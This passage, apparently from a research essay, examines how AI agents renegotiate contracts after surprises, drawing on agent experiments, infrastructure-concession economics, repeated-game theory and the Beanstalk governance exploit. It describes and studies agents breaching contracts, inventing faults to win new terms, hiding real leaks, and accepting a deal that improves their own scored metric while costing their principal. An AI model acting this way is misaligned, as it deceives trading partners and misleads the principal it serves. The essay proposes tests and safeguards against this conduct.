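The players caused more trouble. On boards where each needed two chips from the other, their contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, whether in code or in ordinary language, so they had to arrange the rest during play. In the version with promises, both players reached the corner in 79% of these games with the list of squares, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract. Agents with ordinary-language contracts offered and accepted fewer new deals. When they declined to trade, they cited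 the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with the list. They apparently treated an incomplete agreement as complete.

Agents in ContractSim breached contracts, but an agent can also fail by keeping to a contract so closely that it misses a later deal both sides need.

### Why these breaches are not revisions

Neither study gave agents a procedure for changing their contract after a surprise. In ContractSim, the agents couldn't message each other once the contract began. A caterer facing a loss could only deliver anyway or breach, unless its contract included one of the clauses for shortfalls.

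The customers that withheld the last payment already had their dishes, so they had no case for revising the agreement, but the caterer whose costs exceeded its remaining payments might have had one. In the setting with the 20-dollar caterer, a pizza was worth 12 dollars to the customer, and its ingredients cost between 4 and 8 dollars before delivery losses. A higher payment could often have made both sides better off than stopping. The researchers correctly counted both cases as breaches, but we can't tell from that count which agents would have asked for new terms if they could, or how honestly they would have explained why.

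The shocks weren't unforeseen either, because the caterer's prompt listed every possible price and loss. The board game has no shocks, and Wyse and colleagues note that precise contracts may do worse in volatile conditions, where agents can't foresee every outcome. Both groups leave renegotiation to later research.

Other 2026 experiments come closer to testing commitments that agents can revise when something unforeseen happens. Yao and colleagues allowed renegotiation in their hold-up game, but told both agents every possible move and payoff beforehand. Huang and colleagues let fishing agents change their catch limits, but the only shock was variation in how fast the fish multiplied.

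### A test for unforeseen events

A better test would introduce an event that the agents hadn't considered when they signed. ContractSim's computing version could include a leak like the one in the hospital's contract, which the prompts would not mention. The researchers would also vary the price of processors, which the agents do expect to change. This produces four versions of the game:

| | Prices stay the same | Prices double |
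|---|---|---|
| Leak | Supplier should report it and seek new terms | The same, but it also has a motive to exaggerate |
| No leak | Supplier should perform | Supplier should perform, but has a motive to invent a fault |

A model might foresee the leak even if the prompt doesn't mention it, because it may have read about similar faults during training. Before the test, the researchers could ask many separate copies of the model to list what might go wrong, and discard any event that appears on a list. They should not ask the copy that will play the game, since the question could prompt it to write a broader contract.

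*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) creates a gap by hiding one clause of a real contract from a model, then asks it to decide a dispute that the clause would have settled. One hidden clause entitled an agency to its commission even if an artist's performance never took place. This tests how a model fills a gap as an outsider to the contract, but someone had foreseen the problem and written a clause for it.

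The researchers would also have to check that the supplier could have kept its promise when it was made. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise to do things they have no means of doing. If a supplier's agent had promised a service it could never run, its failure to deliver would not show how it handles a change in circumstances.

Each game should let the supplier propose new terms, pause the service for an inspection or pay to leave. Some groups of agents should play without these rights, so that the researchers can see whether suppliers use the rights instead of breaching the agreement or only as extra excuses.

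The test needs two scores for the supplier because either alone would reward a bad policy. Bad rigidity is the share of games with a leak in which the supplier sees evidence of it but keeps running the program. The false-claim rate is the share of games without a leak in which the supplier invents a reason to change the contract. An agent that never seeks a change has 100% bad rigidity and no false claims, while one that always invents an excuse has no bad rigidity and a 100% false-claim rate. An agent that responds to 80% of real leaks and invents a fault in 10% of the other games does much better than both.

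*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides a useful rule for scoring false claims. A grader checks every factual claim an agent makes against the known facts. An invented deadline or technical limit counts as false even if the agent phrases it politely or makes true statements elsewhere. The rule doesn't count omissions, so the researchers would need to record separately when a supplier hides a real leak.

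The customer's agent should also be tested, with the same report of a leak in games where the report is true and games where it is false, and a tool for checking. An agent that doesn't check will either accept false reports or reject true ones. In a similar test in Wei and colleagues' office chat, a coworker sometimes claims that a promised action is impossible, for example because a meeting room is closed. Four of the six models used the checking tool in at most 35% of these cases, while Qwen3.8-27B used it in 56% and gpt-6.1-sol in 65%.

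In that experiment, though, the claim came from a colleague rather than a trading partner with money at stake, and one tool call was enough to check it. A supplier's claim about its own machines would be harder to check, so the proposed test should vary the cost of an inspection. Each round of testing would also need new events, because later models could learn about the old ones from published results.

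## Abuse of the power to revise

An agent can abuse its right to revise by lying, as when a supplier invents a fault to get new terms. Without lying, it can also sign a contract it never meant to keep, or count on its partner to forgive a breach. It can take control of the rule for making changes, or agree on a change that leaves somebody else worse off.

### Bidding low and renegotiating later

In the hold-up problem, one side exploits the other's dependence once the money is spent. A bidder can plan to do this before it signs. Suppose suppliers X and Y compete for a contract worth 80,000 dollars a month to the hospital. The work would cost X 30,000 and Y 33,000. If nobody can renegotiate, X wins by bidding just under 33,000.

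Now suppose the winner can threaten to stop work once the hospital depends on it, and so obtain a share of the hospital's monthly gain of 62,500. X would get 20%, and Y, which bargains better, would get 30%. X can then bid as little as 17,500, because its share of the gain would bring its income up to 30,000. Y could go as low as 12,900, so it wins by bidding just under 17,500, even though its costs are higher than X's. It later adds its 30% share to its price, and the hospital pays about 36,250 a month.

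The example follows a model that Engel (2023), in *Infrastructure and Corruption*, uses to explain low bids for public works. If a project is worth *W*, and a firm with cost θ expects to get a share ρ of the buyer's gain by renegotiating, the firm breaks even with a bid of

θ − ρ(*W* − θ)/(1 − ρ).

A firm's skill at renegotiating can make up for its inefficiency. *The company you keep* applies this idea to countries and finds that those more inclined to renegotiate attract firms that are less efficient but better at renegotiating. As a result, these countries pay more for transport infrastructure.

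The best-known data come from concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments hired private firms to run services such as roads and water supply, usually for 15 to 30 years. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) examined more than 1,000 concessions from the mid-1980s to 2000. A discussion draft, *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014), updated the figures.

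| | Share renegotiated, 2004 study | Average time to renegotiation | Share renegotiated, 2014 update | Average time to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% | 2.2 years | 68% | 1.0 year |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years | 78% | 0.9 years |
| Water and sanitation | 74% | 1.6 years | 87% | 0.8 years |

In the 2004 study, the firm alone asked for the change in 61% of cases, the government alone in 26%, and both together in 13%. Renegotiation raised the prices users paid in 62% of cases and lowered them in 19%. Outside telecommunications, firms that had won a competitive auction renegotiated 46% of their contracts, compared with 8% for firms that had negotiated directly with the government. Guasch suggests that these latter firms got generous terms at the start and so had less reason to renegotiate.

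Guasch's cases include the 1996 auction of a Mexican railway. The winners offered 1.5 billion dollars for 80% of the line, three times the next bid. After their financial backers pulled out, the government let them buy 55% for 700 million, which cut the price per share by about a third. The new price per share was still roughly twice the runner-up's, but the government negotiated in secret and gave the other bidders no chance to compete for the new deal.

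### Which renegotiations had a good reason

The high rates of renegotiation don't prove that most cases were abuses. Guasch accepts renegotiation if the contract provides for it or a major unexpected event makes it necessary. The clearest candidate for such an event is the devaluation that followed Argentina's financial crisis of late 2001. Concession firms typically earned pesos and owed dollars, and almost all of the country's concessions went into renegotiation.

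Even this example is open to dispute. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2021), in *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, regard devaluation as an ordinary business risk that other companies in the country bear without help. They would protect a firm from government actions aimed at its project, such as a rule change that takes its profits. They also argue that events spread over several decades can't explain why so many firms renegotiate within three years of winning a contract.

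Low bids can't explain every early renegotiation either, because governments often start them. Guasch and colleagues report that governments led 84% of the changes to Chilean road concessions from 1993 to 2010, and 64% in Peru. Some governments wanted works that the original plans had left out.

Chile changed its law in 2010. A panel of experts now reviews large renegotiations, and the government must hold an open auction for additional works, in which the original firm can't bid. Engel compares renegotiations during construction under the old and new laws. In transport projects, they fell from 27.6% of investment to 0.9%. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed. It also can't separate the effect of the panel from that of the auctions. But the drop is so large that the reform probably caused much of it.

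### Punishments that both sides want to forgive

A government could also discourage low bids by letting the bidder fail, but it would then lose the service, so it may prefer to renegotiate. Two agents that swap machine time can face the same temptation. Suppose they swap every day, with a 90% chance of continuing after each day, and agree that if either keeps its hour, both will keep theirs from then on. An agent that cheats would get 3 today and 1 a day afterwards, for an expected total of 12. Swapping throughout has an expected total of 20, so the threat looks strong enough to deter cheating.

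The day after an agent cheats, however, carrying out the threat is worth only 10 to each agent, while forgiving the cheating is worth 20. If the agents can talk, they will agree to forgive it. An agent that expects to be forgiven one time gets 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 by cheating, compared with 20 by not cheating, so the threat no longer deters it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, asked which agreements can survive such conversations. They start with plans that no player would want to abandon alone, whatever has happened so far. Such a plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no situation in which both players would rather follow the part of the plan meant for a different situation. The agreement above fails this test because, after a breach, both agents prefer the part meant for partners who have never cheated. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same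 definition in 1989.

The remedy is a punishment that benefits the victim. After A cheats, it must give B its hour for one day while B keeps its own, and then they resume swapping. If A refuses, it faces the same punishment the next day.

| What happens from today | Cheater's expected total | Victim's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| They swap every day | 20 | 20 |
| One day of penance, then swapping | 18 | 21 |
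| Both keep their hours for good | 10 | 10 |

B now loses 1 by forgiving A, so it won't. Cheating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2 to A, less than the 20 it gets by cooperating. When the penance is due, refusing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, less than the 18 A gets by accepting, so A accepts. This works if the chance of continuing is at least 50%, the same minimum the original threat needed when nobody could forgive. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply to other work on the subject, Farrell and Maskin (1989) credit van Damme with earlier observations about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they extend to other games.

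Under their general condition, players who care enough about the future can sustain an agreement with payoffs *v*₁ and *v*₂ if there is a suitable punishment for each player who cheats. The punishment for player 1 must keep player 1's payoff below *v*₁ even if it makes its best reply, while giving player 2 at least *v*₂. The punishment for player 2 must do the same with the roles reversed.

Some games have no such punishment. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a tie gives both players 0. The players could take turns winning and average 1/2 each. But however player 2 punishes player 1, player 1's best reply earns it at least as much as player 2 gets. So no renegotiation-proof agreement does better than playing at random, which gives each player 1/3.

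Forgiveness is also a weak point only if the players can't commit to a stricter standard. Farrell and Maskin call a weakly renegotiation-proof plan strongly renegotiation-proof if no other weakly renegotiation-proof plan would ever be better for both players. The one-day penance passes this test. It lowers the agents' combined total from 40 to 39, but any change that helped one agent would hurt the other. Keeping both hours forever is only weakly renegotiation-proof.

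Governments have mostly forgiven firms that ask for new terms after winning a contract. Guasch cites a count in which only 48 of 2,485 private infrastructure projects from 1990 to 2001 ended with the private firm leaving. In one exception, the company Azurix offered 277 million dollars in 1999 for a water concession in the province of Buenos Aires, when the next highest bid was 15 million. It soon asked for new terms, the government refused, and Azurix left in 2002. Guasch thinks more governments should accept such failures, because refusing once to renegotiate would make later bidders more careful.

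A deposit makes refusal less painful. Guasch and colleagues suggest that firms put up at least 15% of the investment as a performance bond. If the money goes to the injured party, that party has less reason to forgive, but it also has a reason not to forgive when it should. In the machine swap, for example, B gains a free hour from A's penance even if A kept its own hour only because its machine had caught fire.

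### Taking over the amendment rule

When many agents share an agreement, they may let a majority change it. Anyone who obtains a majority, even briefly, can then rewrite the agreement. Beanstalk Farms, a financial project on the Ethereum blockchain, gave users votes in proportion to how much of its currency they owned. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed enough to win a vote and used it to take the project's money.

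According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker made a proposal, waited the 24 hours that an emergency procedure required, and then used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The project lost about $182 million on 17 April, of which the attacker kept about $76 million. Some accounts merge the two figures. For example, Schneier (2022), in *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft*, says the full $182 million was transferred to the attacker. Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that the project later offered the attacker a reward for returning 90% of the money.

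The program counted the votes correctly, but it let someone with no lasting interest in the project vote, and it let an emergency procedure move everyone's money. A rule that counted only votes held since before the proposal would have made a loan of a few seconds useless, but it would not have stopped a patient attacker who bought a majority. Limiting the emergency procedure to pausing the program would have protected against both kinds of attack, at least until the ordinary procedure took over.

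An earlier case shows why people want such powers. In June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, to move out tens of millions of dollars' worth of currency. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending it for several weeks. In July, most of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the ledger that gave investors their money back. A minority objected and continued the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

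In this case the revision undid a loss, and the delay gave people time to agree on it. But the fund's own program did not provide for the change. The people who ran the underlying network overrode the program's result. Because an escrow program is only as hard to revise as the network it runs on, a majority with worse motives could also override what a program does with an honest agent's deposit.

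### Making somebody else pay

Two parties can freely agree on a revision that is bad for people who have no say in it, such as future voters and governments. In Engel, Fischer and Galetovic's *Soft budgets and endogenous renegotiations in transport PPPs*, a government that may lose the next election asks a road-building firm for extra works now and promises payment later. The firm agrees because its contract will also bind the next government.

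The incentive can be large. Suppose a government has a budget of 1 to divide between two periods, and spending *I* in a period gives the public a benefit of √*I*. Spending half in each period is best for the public. But a government that has probability *p* of staying in office, and counts the second period only if it stays, would spend 1/(1 + *p*²) in the first period. With an even chance of staying, it would spend 80% of the budget in the first period.

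Engel and colleagues find that in Colombia, Peru and Chile, at least 60% of the money promised in renegotiations was left for later governments to pay. Auctioning the additional works doesn't solve this problem in their model, because the current government can still buy more now and have its successors pay for it. They propose counting renegotiated sums as public spending when the government agrees to them.

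An AI agent could do the same to its own principal. Suppose the hospital will judge its agent on spending up to the end of August. The supplier offers to cut the price by 10,000 dollars a month from June to August and raise it by 15,000 a month from September to December. The agent would appear to save 30,000 dollars by the end of August, but the hospital would lose 30,000 over the full seven months. The supplier wouldn't need to bribe the agent, because accepting the offer would already improve the result the hospital judges it on.

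Human representatives sometimes take bribes when contracts are renegotiated. Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, paid officials to favour it in auctions and renegotiations. According to the World Bank, the company won contracts with low bids and then renegotiated them. *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel and colleagues, 2021) compares 88 of its projects in eight countries. Costs rose by 70.8% after renegotiation in projects with bribes and by 5.6% in those without. The bribed projects may have differed in other ways, so bribery may not explain the whole gap. But for 30 of the projects, court documents and press reports link bribes to better terms in renegotiation.

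An agent can use an unforeseen event as an excuse to abuse its power to revise a commitment. *Corruption, Contract Renegotiation and Cost Increases* notes that parties formally justify renegotiations by citing unforeseen contingencies but often use the renegotiations to inflate costs in ways that make bribery easier.

Outsiders can lose even if both agents serve their principals perfectly. After the leak, moving the hospital's program to isolated processors gives the hospital and the supplier a combined gain of 50,000 dollars a month. If they could keep the leak secret and avoid all claims, the old service would also be worth 80,000 − 30,000 = 50,000 dollars a month to them. If moving the program cost anything, secrecy would be the more profitable revision. Secrecy would count as a Pareto improvement between the two parties because that calculation leaves out the patients.

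### What each safeguard blocks and delays

The usual safeguards stop different abuses, and each can get in the way of a revision that the parties really need.

| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | Genuine emergency it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A sudden takeover, if someone can object in time | A fault that does harm every night |
| Consent of all parties | A change that one party imposes on another | A fault that one party profits from ignoring |
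| Independent verification | An ordinary loss presented as a disaster | A new kind of fault that inspectors don't know how to test for |
| Limits on how far terms can move | A low bid followed by a large price rise | A shock that calls for a large change |
| Guaranteed minimum payoffs | A change that takes away one party's whole share | A loss too large for every guarantee to survive |
| Approval by a principal | A deal that helps an agent look good at its principal's expense | A fault that appears while the principal is asleep |

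Colombia and Peru ban renegotiation in a concession's first years, which is a long version of the notice period. Under a three-year ban, supplier Y would lose 15,500 dollars a month, or 558,000 in total, before it could raise its price. If it then made a profit of 3,250 a month, it would need 14 more years to recover the money. The same ban would keep the hospital's program running on leaking processors for years. A notice period also achieves nothing if nobody is watching, as happened in the 24 hours before the Beanstalk vote.

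Requiring both parties to consent to a revision protects each from the other, but it does little to stop a provider from bidding low and asking for more later, since a hospital that can't do without the service will agree to pay. The parties can also agree to forgive each other and to pass costs to outsiders.

Independent verification depends on the inspector's honesty. Campos and colleagues report that Peruvian law required an arbitration panel to approve one of Odebrecht's road agreements, and that prosecutors say the company paid two panel members $110,000. A panel whose members had no stake in the result could still make honest claims easier. Guasch also proposes charging a firm a large fee to request a renegotiation and refunding it if the claim succeeds.

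A simple cap on price changes is crude. A 10% cap would stop Y from raising its bid of 17,500 above 19,250, which is far below its costs, but it would also rule out a fall from 50,000 to 35,000 when the hospital moves to 60 isolated processors. Guasch and colleagues recommend limiting the parties' gains instead, so that a revision leaves the value of the original bargain unchanged. The original contract gave the hospital a gain of 30,000 a month and the supplier 20,000. With isolated processors, a price of 40,000 gives them the same gains. A supplier that had bid below its costs would gain nothing from a revision, because it would keep its loss. This rule requires honest cost figures, and it can't restore both sides' gains if the event has made the service less valuable overall.

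Guaranteed minimum payoffs can backfire. Many concessions contained a "financial equilibrium" clause entitling the firm to a fair return on its investment. Firms that had bid too low used it to demand higher prices, and Guasch and colleagues count it as a reform that Chile and Peru abandoned such clauses. According to *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, such adjustments turn a fixed price into something close to a promise to cover the firm's costs, so the firm has less reason to control them. A safer guarantee would protect what a party already owns, for example by letting members of a shared fund withdraw their deposits before any change takes effect.

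If revisions needed a principal's approval, the hospital could reject its agent's deal with higher prices from September, provided somebody checked the cost up to December. This safeguard works badly if the agent writes the only summary the principal reads. It also doesn't protect patients if the hospital itself wants to keep the leak secret, so a contract that affects outsiders needs an inspector who can report to them or to a regulator.

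The emergency pause described earlier avoids much of this delay, because the supplier can stop harmful work immediately while a new price waits for notice, inspection and approval. Beanstalk's emergency procedure instead allowed a fast decision to move money. A pause can also cause harm. If the hospital can't get urgent scans read elsewhere, the contract needs a backup service before it can allow a pause.

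### Fast agents, copies and new names

Software can make many small changes before anyone notices. Suppose a contract allows price rises of up to 1% at a time without a principal's approval. Seventy such rises double the price, which would take just over a minute if two agents revised their contract every second. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the last approval. Notice periods should also give the principal time to respond, since a program can examine a proposal in seconds but its principal may be away for the weekend.

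Speed also has advantages. Agents that trade every minute can punish a breach with a short penance, so a mistaken punishment does little harm. An inspector's program could test a claim before the next delivery is due.

Copying weakens any rule that counts agents. If each agent has one vote, a company can run a thousand copies and outvote everyone else. Votes should belong to principals, or to deposits that the voter has held for some time. Three inspectors that are copies of one model may all miss the same fault, so their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion. A copy can still be useful as a reviewer. The hospital could ask a fresh copy of its agent to examine the supplier's offer, without judging that copy on spending up to August.

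An agent that can change its name can avoid punishment. In the machine swap, A could cheat, abandon its old name and find a partner that knows nothing about it. If this is free, cheating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and the one-day penance no longer deters it. Charging each new agent an entry fee of just over 1.1 makes cheating unprofitable. An honest newcomer would still pay the fee, because swapping is worth 10 more than going without.

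The fee has to rise with the largest amount an agent could steal. If one breach could bring in 1,000 instead of 3, the fee would have to be about 1,100, and no honest agent would pay it to gain 10. A refundable deposit of that size would cost an honest agent only the use of the money while it trades. But an agent that hasn't imagined how a partner could steal 1,000 has no reason to ask for so large a deposit.
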